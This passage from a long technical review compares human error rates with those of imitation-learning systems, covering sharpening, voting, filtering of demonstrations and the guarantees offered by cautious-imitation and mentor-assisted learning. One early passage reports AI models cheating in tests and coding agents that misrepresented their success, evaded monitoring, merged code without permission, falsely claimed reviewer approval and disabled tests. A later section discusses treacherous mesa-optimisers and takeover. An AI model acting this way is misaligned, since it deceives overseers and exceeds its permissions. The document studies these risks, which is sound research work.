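| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All these models began by imitating human text, and the text available to different developers probably doesn't differ that much in dishonesty. Even among Google's models, the rate ranges from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Most of the variation therefore presumably comes from later training and differences in ability, although the tracker does not test the cause. Each variant ran only five times, so the lowest rate may be based on a handful of runs, and the small difference between the first two models could easily be due to chance.

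People cheat too, and human text contains plenty of cheating for a model to learn from. An employee might well delete another team's file and keep quiet about it. But the tests have no human comparison group, so we cannot say whether 0.8 per cent is higher or lower than the human rate in the same scenarios. It would be surprising if people cheated in more than half of such tasks.

Cheating that a model learns through reinforcement may spread the way the effects of contaminated data do. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. If that holds generally, one badly designed score could do as much damage as a set of dishonest demonstrators, and choosing demonstrators carefully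 would not prevent it.

The post *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analysed 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions, or roughly 170, and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved work. Others reasoned that they should not switch off a test and then switched it off.

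In Reason's terms these are violations, so the human rates for slips and lapses are the wrong comparison. Those rates are also per action, not per session. If a session contained a hundred actions, 2 per cent per session would be about 2 in 10,000 per action, which looks similar to a good operator's rate of pressing the wrong button. A proper comparison would require counting how often human programmers doing similar work claim approvals they never received, per session or per action.

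## Removing errors from human demonstrations

An exact imitator errs as often as its demonstrators, but its owners do not have to use it exactly as trained. When operators are told to close breaker A, nearly all of them close it, and the few who slip do so on different days and often in different ways. The imitator therefore assigns almost all the probability to the correct action and only a little to each error. Having it always do what people usually do would remove most slips without anyone having to identify them, and could make it more reliable than any of its demonstrators.

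### Chess programs that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess. They made three sets from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, capping player ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a model on each set. The training data contained only the text of the moves and each game's result, without the rules, the players' ratings or labels for good moves. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

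The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played their highest-probability move. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is much like a player rated 1500 who sometimes blunders at random, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who does the same. If so, the errors that stronger players still make are ones they share. The stronger groups' moves were less varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, but this is limited support because such positions occur mainly in openings and endgames.

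Always playing the most likely move raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if the method mostly removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that plain imitation cannot have this effect if every member of the imitated group is equally likely to face each situation. An exact imitator acts like each member in turn, so its average result is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best member's. All of the improvement comes from favouring the more likely moves. They add that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

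*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test in which simulated experts wrote about invented facts. Each expert was right about a random fifth of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts was right more than 80 per cent of the time when it always chose its most likely answer, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it had learned. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. However, the researchers made the experts' errors independent, and they acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions.

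### Sharpening

The chess models favoured likely moves through a setting called temperature. If a model gives the possible actions probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then at temperature τ it chooses action i with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / (p₁^(1/τ) + p₂^(1/τ) + …).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, each probability is squared and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Close to zero, the model almost always takes the most likely action. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the word "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of, and lowering the temperature is the simplest example.

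Suppose that people make an error once in 100 times and otherwise all take the same correct action. At temperature 0.5 the error's probability becomes

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²) = 0.000102,

or about 1 in 10,000. The operators' wrong breaker, at one in 1,000, would become one in a million. Sharpening works equally well on errors that the imitator added itself. An imitator that disabled an alarm once in 1,000 orders, when people did so once in a million, would also come down to about one in a million.

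This depends on correct behaviour being concentrated on one action. Suppose that operators have to write a report after a fault. 95 per cent describe the fault honestly, in 100 different wordings that are all equally common, and 5 per cent write "no fault found". Each honest wording then has a probability of only 0.95 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the false report becomes

0.05² / (0.05² + 100 × 0.0095²) = 0.217,

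or about 22 per cent. If the imitator always chose the likeliest report, it would write "no fault found" every time, although 95 per cent of its teachers were honest.

If there are m equally likely correct actions and one error with probability e, sharpening makes the error more frequent whenever e is greater than (1 − e)/m. The breaker has only one correct action, so the error would need a probability above one half, whereas 1 per cent is enough for the report. Free text usually has far more than 100 acceptable versions, so sharpening could make an erroneous stock phrase more frequent even if its initial probability were much lower than 1 per cent.

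Language models have some protection against this because they normally sharpen each small piece of text as they write it, not the text as a whole. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods differ. If all 100 honest reports start with "The" and the false one starts with "No", the odds at the first word are 95 to 5, and sharpening reduces the false report to about 0.3 per cent. If every honest report starts with a different word, the figure is 22 per cent again. Someone choosing a temperature would have to know where the correct versions start to differ, which is rarely obvious in advance.

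Sharpening also suppresses good judgement when it is rare. If only one operator in ten notices a stuck gauge and stops filling the tank, an imitator sampled at temperature 0.5 will stop about once in 80 times.

### Majority voting

A similar method is to ask the imitator several times and take the most common answer. With two possible answers and three independent votes that are each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong if two or three of the votes are, which has probability

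3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. Five votes would bring it down to about 1 in 100,000.

By the same formula, adding votes makes the result worse if most people make the mistake. If e is 0.6, the majority of three votes is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 votes is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved that the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

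Applying the formula to an average error rate can greatly underestimate the errors that remain, because voting has to work within each situation. The operators who made most of their errors in emergencies averaged about 1.1 errors per 1,000 orders, for which the formula gives fewer than 4 errors per million. But in emergencies, which account for one order in a hundred, three votes reduce the error rate from 10 per cent to only 2.8 per cent. Emergencies alone therefore contribute 280 errors per million orders, nearly eighty times the estimate based on the average.

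How well voting works in practice depends on whether wrong answers agree. Bay and Yearick analysed records of a small language model that had answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time, and the most common answer was right for 45 per cent of the problems. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were split. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 per cent of the problems, so for about 43 per cent it appeared but lost the vote.

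*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small language models' accuracy on most of the difficult science problems tested. Better models might also have this problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that written reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike, although it did not establish that this makes voting measurably worse.

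Polling different models is not a reliable remedy either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were also more likely to agree in their errors. (Identical copies of one system have even more in common.)

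Abreu and colleagues tested a partial remedy: having people contribute mostly on subjects they know. They divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of the whole. A model trained on data from enough of these experts became almost perfectly accurate, provided that they rarely wrote about areas they did not know. The model then learns something closer to the majority view of specialists than the majority view of everyone. This would help with the overflowing tank if the engineers who fitted the wider inlet pipe wrote most of the records about filling it, but in an ordinary depot the operators write most of them.

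### Filtering by reviewers and by conditions

Developers can also remove errors before training, most directly by having someone check the demonstrations. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a frame-by-frame review of recordings in which people steered a robot. Reviewers rejected recordings that contained operator mistakes or in which the robot reacted 300 milliseconds or more after the command.

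Suppose the records cover a million breaker orders, operators closed the wrong breaker in 1,000 of them, and a reviewer misses one error in ten. The reviewer deletes 900 errors and leaves 100, so an exact imitator will close the wrong breaker about once in 10,000 orders instead of once in 1,000. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave 10 if the two reviewers missed errors independently, but they probably don't. If the 100 remaining errors look just like correct work, a second reviewer may find none of them.

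Reviewers also reject good work. A reviewer who rejected 1 per cent of the correct actions would delete 9,990 of them along with the 900 errors, so more than nine in ten of the deleted actions would be correct. Losing them does little harm if all correct actions are alike, but a lot if the reviewer tends to reject unusual actions that were right in unusual situations.

It can be easier to filter demonstrations by the conditions in which people worked. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess model on 1.07 billion of the 7.95 billion games in the Lichess archive. He kept only games in which both players were rated at least 1800, and cut each game off once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. The time cutoff removes many errors made under time pressure without anyone having to judge each move. Further training on players rated 2200 or more raised the model's rating against an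 engine from 1837 to 1890, though the extra training itself may account for some of the gain. The same approach could backfire in a power station. In the earlier example, leaving out emergencies would remove 91 per cent of the errors, but also every record of how operators handle an emergency.

Another option is to prevent the errors. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novice robot operators make more errors than experts, and proposes giving operators written feedback right after each recording to improve the next one.

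### Filtering by outcomes and learned scores

Checking outcomes takes less work than checking actions, but it misses most errors. In the fuel depot, only one in 10,000 wrong valve openings led to a fire. Deleting every record that ended in a fire would leave the rest of the wrong openings for the imitator to copy.

Robot trials fail far more often than depots catch fire, so their outcomes give developers more information, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) released 3,718 labelled robot episodes and warns that each label is one operator's judgement. Successful episodes end when the task is complete, while failed ones continue until the operator stops them, so a program could learn to recognise failures from two accidental clues, their length and the idle movement at the end.

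Developers with too many records for people to check can train a model to score them, but the model needs examples of both good and bad behaviour. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the large collections of robot demonstrations are mostly successes, so they contain few examples near the boundary between acceptable work and failure. Newer collections add some, including one with about 5,000 failures labelled by cause. *Physical AI* recommends measuring how often an automatic judge of success accepts a failure, because accepted failures will enter the training data as good examples.

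Filtering demonstrations by quality does not guarantee a better robot. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each demonstration helped or harmed the trained robot's success, using trial runs and a mathematical approximation that avoids retraining. In one experiment, the demonstrations showed two ways of putting a recycling bin under a shelf, and twice as many people slid it as picked it up. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. A robot trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. Filters based on quality did not help, because they rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as worse. Filtering by estimated effect on success produced robots that succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of 25 trials.

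The benefits of filtering also varied between tasks. On a difficult simulated task for two robot arms, training on less than a third of the demonstrations gave better results than training on all of them. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, including those that people had graded as poor. Bad demonstrations can contain useful information about situations that the good ones never reach. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that a simple version of this kind of scoring also left many situations uncovered, because it kept selecting near-duplicates.

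Some developers therefore label errors instead of deleting them. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model trained with the help of a second network, which estimates how far the robot is from finishing its task. Actions that bring success sufficiently closer get the label "positive" and the rest "negative". The robot learns from both, and in use its instructions always ask for positive actions. Together with practice on the real tasks and human corrections, this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. The method labels every human correction as positive, although Amin and colleagues say that even experts do not intervene with consistent quality. *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that also trains on failures. Its training data include quality scores from 1 to 5 and marks where people saw a mistake, so users can ask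 the robot for top quality and no mistakes.

Labelling does not make reviewers more accurate. If they miss one wrong breaker in ten, actions labelled "no mistake" still include one wrong closing in about 10,000, the same as after deletion. A model trained on labelled mistakes also learns how to make them, and could do so if given the wrong label.

### Losing the examples of recovery

A developer who deletes every episode containing an error also loses the examples of people noticing and correcting errors. Deletion removes a lot of data too, especially when episodes are long. With one error per 1,000 actions, the developer would delete about 10 per cent of 100-action episodes and 63 per cent of 1,000-action episodes.

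Losing these recoveries can cancel the benefit of filtering. The depot worker opened the wrong valve about once in 1,000 times and corrected about nine in ten of those errors, which left one uncorrected error in 10,000 openings. Suppose a filter removes nine in ten of the episodes with a wrong valve, and too few recoveries remain for the imitator to learn from. The imitator will open the wrong valve once in 10,000 times and never correct it, so uncorrected errors will be as common as before, even though errors overall are ten times rarer. A filter that removed fewer of these episodes, or that missed mostly the ones without a recovery, could make the imitator more dangerous than the worker.

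Recoveries from errors are already scarce in robot data. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a widely used collection, and found a recovery in only 3.68 per cent of episodes. To collect recoveries deliberately, they had an operator watch a partly trained robot and take over when it seemed about to fail. The operator moved the robot back to a familiar position, then completed that step of the task. The robot learned from the operator's movements, but not from its own actions that had led to the problem.

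With five hours of data, including ordinary demonstrations, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt successfully in 78 per cent of 60 trials. An earlier project needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75 per cent, but the robots and set-ups differed, so this comparison is only approximate. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, the method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations. It also did better than having operators push the task forward without first going back. Robots that made more recovery movements succeeded more often.

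The same principle could apply to records of human work. If a worker opens a valve by mistake and then corrects it, a developer can leave the mistake out of training and keep the correction as an example of what to do next. This takes more effort than deleting the episode, because someone has to mark where the error ends and the recovery begins. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses recordings of people recovering from failures with their own hands, which are cheaper to collect. A robot can learn from these when to retreat or retry and by how much, but it still has to learn the movements from robot data.

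### Which errors each method removes

| Method | Slips and lapses | Mistakes most people share | Violations | Errors too rare to be in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Removes most if one correct action dominates | Makes them more frequent | Removes rare ones, strengthens common ones | Reduces them if the imitator knows the right action |
| Majority voting | Removes most if votes are independent | Makes them more frequent | Removes rare ones, strengthens common ones | Reduces them if the imitator knows the right action |
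| Reviewers | Remove visible ones | Remove them only if the reviewer knows better | Remove those that leave a trace | No effect |
| Outcomes | Remove the few that cause harm | Remove those that end badly | Remove the few that cause harm | No effect |
| Learned scores | Depends on the examples behind the score | Likely to repeat the labellers' mistakes | Likely to miss concealed ones | No direct effect |

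Violations are harder to remove than they may appear from the table. If most railway workers cut corners to finish on time, sharpening makes a model that imitates them cut corners more consistently. Sharpening could also favour false entries on inspection sheets even when only a few workers falsify them, because the false entries may all be "normal" while the honest ones vary, as in the example of the fault reports. And when a language model is continuing a text that only a malicious person would have started, the most likely continuation may be malicious, in which case sharpening or voting will select it more reliably.

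Filtering can do little about the rarest errors. If people do something catastrophic once in a million runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 recorded runs contain no example of it, so even a perfect reviewer would probably have nothing to delete. The imitator may still give the action too high a probability, as with the disabled alarm. Sharpening would reduce that probability in a familiar situation, where the correct action is clearly the most likely. In an unfamiliar situation, the catastrophic action may be the imitator's first choice, and voting among its own answers would not reveal this.

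## Safety guarantees for pure imitation

An imitator could ask a person what to do when it meets an unfamiliar situation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe a cautious imitator that does this, and they prove limits on how likely an event can become when the imitator takes over from its demonstrator.

Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the learner's environment resets at regular intervals, so a driving system that crashed would have an undamaged car after the next reset. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their imitator learns while acting, in a single continuous run, and cannot undo its errors, so their theorems are a natural place to look for a guarantee about rare, irreversible accidents.

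### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action in every situation, and each has a weight, the probability that it is the true model. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the models that gave that action a high probability and lowers the others. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged.

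Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it, where α is a small threshold the designers choose. Suppose α is 0.01 and four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.091 and 0.009. The first three stay. The fourth would need a weight of at least 0.01, so it drops out, though it can return if later evidence favours it.

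The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one. The imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action with the remaining probability, θ.

For example, suppose the order is to close breaker A, and three plausible models put the operator's chance of closing B at 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.004. The lowest probabilities are 0.996 for A and 0.0005 for B, which add up to 0.9965, so the imitator asks the operator in the remaining 35 of every 10,000 orders. If the true rate is 0.001, the imitator and the operator together will close B about 5 times in 10,000 orders, half as often as the operator would alone. As the operator's answers narrow the list down to the true model, this rate rises to the operator's own 10 in 10,000.

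Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves once it is clear that the recommendations do not fit their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times per run, for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left.

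### What the theorems establish

Let w be the weight of the true model at the start and |A| the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If we cube θ at each step and add up the results over an endless run, the expected total is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because this total is finite, θ has to shrink. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but its questions become rarer and rarer.

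The second theorem shows that the true model stays among the plausible ones for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's starting weight. The demonstrator's behavior may by chance make the true model look wrong and lower its weight. But the reciprocal of the weight does not rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls to α is at most α/w.

The next two theorems apply while the true model remains plausible. The imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, and the KL divergence between them over a run of t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3). The average divergence per step therefore falls towards zero.

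Theorem 5 is the one about harm. Let p be the probability that some event, such as a fire, happens within t steps with the demonstrator in charge. Let x be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the true model plausible throughout. The proof arrives at

x × e^(−K/∛x) ≤ p, where K = ∛(t²s).

The left side grows with x, so a small enough p forces x to be small. Solving approximately for x gives the published limit:

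x ≤ K³ / (ln(K³/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + K/(3∛p)))³.

If the demonstrator would never cause the event, p is zero and so is x. Otherwise the limit depends on the logarithm of p, so it falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer.

### The premises

The true demonstrator has to be one of the models on the list, an assumption called realizability. The list can contain every program that computes its action probabilities in linear time, so the assumption is mild in theory. But Cohen and colleagues concede that any model of a person will in practice differ somewhat from the person.

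A mismatch can lead the imitator to make errors without asking for help. In an earlier example, operators erred once in 10,000 orders on ordinary days and once in ten during emergencies. Suppose every model on the list uses a single error rate for all days. The models will converge on the average, about 1.1 errors per thousand orders. On ordinary days the imitator will err eleven times as often as the operators, and it will hardly ever ask them for help because its models make nearly the same predictions.

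The designers also have to set α below w, preferably by a few orders of magnitude, although nobody knows w in advance. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model, but if it is too small, the imitator makes more queries and every proved limit becomes weaker except the one on discarding the true model.

Finally, the limits on KL divergence and on harm require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator must respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions. People may not meet this condition. In the German plant records, workers were far less reliable in sequences they rarely performed. An operator who only answers an imitator's occasional questions could similarly lose practice and become a less reliable demonstrator than the one in the records.

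### Theorem 5 at human error rates

The calculations in this part are our own, not those of Cohen and colleagues. Consider a substation with two possible actions per order, a run of 1,000 orders, a starting weight w of 0.1 and an α of 0.01. This starting weight is generous, since it amounts to having the true model on a list of only ten equally likely ones. Then

24/w + 12 = 252,

s = 2 × 10⁶ × 252 = 5.04 × 10⁸,

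t²s = 10⁶ × 5.04 × 10⁸ = 5.04 × 10¹⁴,

K = ∛(5.04 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 79,581.

Setting x = 1 in the inequality from the proof makes the left side e^(−K), so the limit on x drops below 1 only if p is smaller than e⁻⁷⁹⁵⁸¹, or about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶². That is roughly the chance of tossing 115,000 heads in a row.

For any event more likely than that, Theorem 5 gives a vacuous bound, meaning that its upper limit on a probability is 1 or more and rules nothing out. If p is one in a thousand, the limit is about 18 billion. The bound is also vacuous for the lowest human error rates in the NRC's collection, which are around 10⁻⁴, and even for alyssavance's very low estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for fatal driving decisions.

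Other values of w and α do not help enough, as the table shows.

| Case | w | α | Steps | Chance of losing the true model (at most) | p must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation example | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶² |
| One step only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻³⁴⁶ |
| True model almost certain at the start | About 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁷ |
| True model very unlikely to drop out | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10 to the power of minus 3.5 billion |

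Theorem 5 also does not cover runs in which the true model drops out, which could happen in one run in ten in the substation example (fifth column). Even if the limit on x were zero, the guarantee would still allow a 10 per cent chance of an accident. A smaller α reduces that chance but makes the limit on x much weaker.

The other limits are just as loose here. The first theorem allows the imitator to ask for help at every one of the first 504 million steps, so the demonstrator could end up choosing every action in that period. The limit on KL divergence averages about 98 nats per order, but a system that closed B on every order would diverge from the operators by only 6.9 nats per order.

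But one step in the proof of Theorem 5 is useful at human error rates. As long as the true model is plausible, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action. Since θ cannot exceed 1, the imitator is at most twice as likely to make an error at any one step. If operators wrongly close B once in a thousand orders, regardless of what happened before, we should expect at most two wrong closings in a thousand orders with the imitator.

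This does not limit harm that builds up over several steps. An imitator might be twice as likely as the operators to take the first step towards an emergency, twice as likely to take the next, and so on, so after t steps the factor could in principle reach 2ᵗ. Theorem 5 is so weak largely because it has to cover every such sequence, including unusual ones in which the imitator asks for help far more than expected. Over a thousand steps it is even weaker than the limit from doubling, which multiplies p by at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and so falls below 1 once p is under e⁻⁶⁹³. With the values in the example, Theorem 5 gives the tighter limit only after about 1.5 billion steps.

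### Could the limits be tighter?

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α⁻³ unfortunate, say they do not know whether anyone can improve it, and describe the area as ripe for research. They suggest letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, which could raise w quickly if the models often disagree. Even in the best case for this approach, shown in the third row of the table, p would still have to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁷.

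The restaurant simulation suggests that the method works much better than the theorems guarantee. If all 531,441 models started with equal weight, the first theorem would limit the total of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual total cannot have averaged much above 487, the number of questions per run. But the simulation was small, and its list of models included the true agent by design.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent is much worse than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, because people may have very good reasons for keeping an event as rare as one in a billion. Most earlier theory treated the first rise as no worse than the second, because it assumed a maximum possible loss. Under Cohen and colleagues' theorem, if people would never do something, the imitator won't either, whatever the constants are.

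This reply is sound for events with zero probability, but it is hard to name a physical action that a person would take with probability below 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶², because a confused operator can press almost any sequence of buttons. Cohen and Hutter's informal argument about extinction, that a takeover would be a very poor imitation of a person, seems more persuasive than Theorem 5. The paper's main achievement is to show that an imitator can, with high probability, converge to its demonstrator while asking it fewer and fewer questions, in a world that never restarts.

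michaelcohen (2021) announced the paper in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and researchers discussed possible improvements in the comments. The post was mainly about mesa-optimisers, parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own. A mesa-optimiser could predict the demonstrator perfectly until a chosen moment and then deviate. michaelcohen acknowledged that if N such models each chose a different moment, eliminating them could take N questions, and that the proved limit was even worse. But he thought this preposterous in practice, because the demonstrator's first few actions would rule out most wrong models.

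Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a method that needs fewer questions. It assumes that there are two possible actions and that the person always acts the same way in the same situation. The designers discard every model with a starting weight below δ and assume that the dangerous models have a combined weight of at most ε. At each step, the system adds up the weight of the models that predict each action. If one action leads by more than ε, it would lead even without the dangerous models, so the system takes it. Otherwise, the system asks the person what to do.

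Paul Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for perfectly consistent people. For inconsistent people, he expected the number of questions to grow with (ε/δ)², and he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at least about 10⁶⁰ questions. A faithful model of a person might take a trillion bits to write down, and he would not be surprised if it needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. michaelcohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, since it has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. If Christiano is right, the faithful model's starting weight is so small that a better proof alone would not make the guarantee practical.

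### Learners that ask for help to avoid irreversible harm

Other researchers have studied learners that pursue a reward and rely on a person, called a mentor, to keep them away from irreversible errors. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, such a learner cannot tell which is which without trying one or asking the mentor. This approach requires more of the mentor than cautious imitation requires of the demonstrator. The cautious imitator does not need a safe demonstrator, because it can model someone who errs once in a thousand orders like any other demonstrator.

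*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the learner a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best plan under it for a while. It takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor has some chance of taking that action in the same situation. Otherwise, the mentor acts instead.

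The method requires a mentor who never takes an action that permanently destroys value, and who takes a best action with probability greater than some ε. With such a mentor, the number of handovers grows with only the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs about ten times as many handovers. The constants are again large. By our calculation, with ten hypotheses, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the limit on lost reward is vacuous for horizons shorter than about 28 million steps, ignoring another constant that the theorem does not specify.

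A single slip can defeat this method. Suppose the mentor is the fuel depot worker, who opens the wrong valve one time in a thousand, and only one such opening in 10,000 starts a fire. The first time the learner sees the worker open the wrong valve, there is probably no fire. But every hypothesis in which that valve can start a disastrous fire also includes a mentor who never opens it, so the observation gives all those hypotheses zero weight. In the remaining hypotheses the valve is harmless, and the learner may now open it whenever that seems beneficial, which could be every time. Even a mentor who errs only once in a thousand answers on average has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one slip in a thousand answers.

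A natural fix is to count an action as safe only if every hypothesis gives it more than some small probability δ. The designers would then need to know an upper limit on the mentor's rate of dangerous errors, and that limit would have to be well below the rate at which the mentor takes the best action. This works for the breaker, where the error rate is 0.001 and the best action's rate is 0.999, but not where the mentor takes the best action as rarely as it makes dangerous errors.

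According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's earlier work instead assumed that the mentor's most likely action was the best one. The substation operators meet that condition even though they sometimes slip. MIRI also mentions results called Catastrophe Mitigation, which require the mentor to be reliable in safe situations but allow the mentor to lose some long-term value in dangerous ones. This seems closer to how people behave.

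### Mentors who are almost always safe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the learner with the mentor rather than with perfection. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's.

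Without further assumptions, a learner that asks the mentor about only a vanishing share of its decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in another.

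The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in the absence of catastrophes, and if advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The learner keeps updating a prediction of what the mentor would do. It acts on that prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. As the number of decisions grows, both the regret and the share of decisions on which the learner asks approach zero.

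*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to learners that must also earn a high reward in a world that never restarts. It also reduced the number of questions, though its limit on the added risk of catastrophe falls slightly more slowly. The growth of each paper's limit on questions depends on how many numbers describe a situation. The next table compares this growth for a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

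| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 method | Questions, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

A camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe, so in many real tasks these limits would allow the learner to ask almost every time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when situations are complex, their rates barely improve on asking every time. They also assume the learner can perfectly measure how similar two situations are, which remains a major open problem.

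Both papers allow the mentor to be imperfect, but a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor doesn't make the learner safe if the mentor is unsafe. Someone who causes a catastrophe once in a thousand decisions has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, so any learner would have almost no regret relative to that mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. With the automatic cut-off, the depot worker causes one fire per 10 million valve openings, which still gives nearly a one in ten chance of a fire over a million openings.

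Both proofs also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. Random slips break this assumption, because the operators close B once in a thousand times for no reason the learner can observe. At that rate, 32,000 answers would include about 32 slips. These should not ruin the learner's running guess, because each one only reduces the weight of the correct policy by a fixed factor. But the learner also stores answers from unfamiliar situations as examples of what is safe. If it stores a slip and later guesses the same wrong action in a similar situation, it will take that action without asking the mentor.

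The learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, has a related weakness. With a mentor's help, it can avoid causing unprecedented events, with a probability as close to one as the designers like, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. But once the mentor has given one patient the wrong dose, a wrong dose is no longer unprecedented and the guarantee does not cover it. Extinction could never become a precedent, so the guarantee suits the worst outcomes better than ordinary accidents.

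Practical systems approximate these ideas by using several neural networks instead of a list of models. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained ten networks to copy an expert controller that balanced a simulated pendulum. The system acts only if the networks roughly agree and their average action is close to the expert's. Otherwise the expert acts, on the assumption that the expert's path is safe. This rule does not block the expert's slips. If the networks correctly choose breaker A while the expert reaches for B, the two actions differ too much, so the expert acts and closes B.

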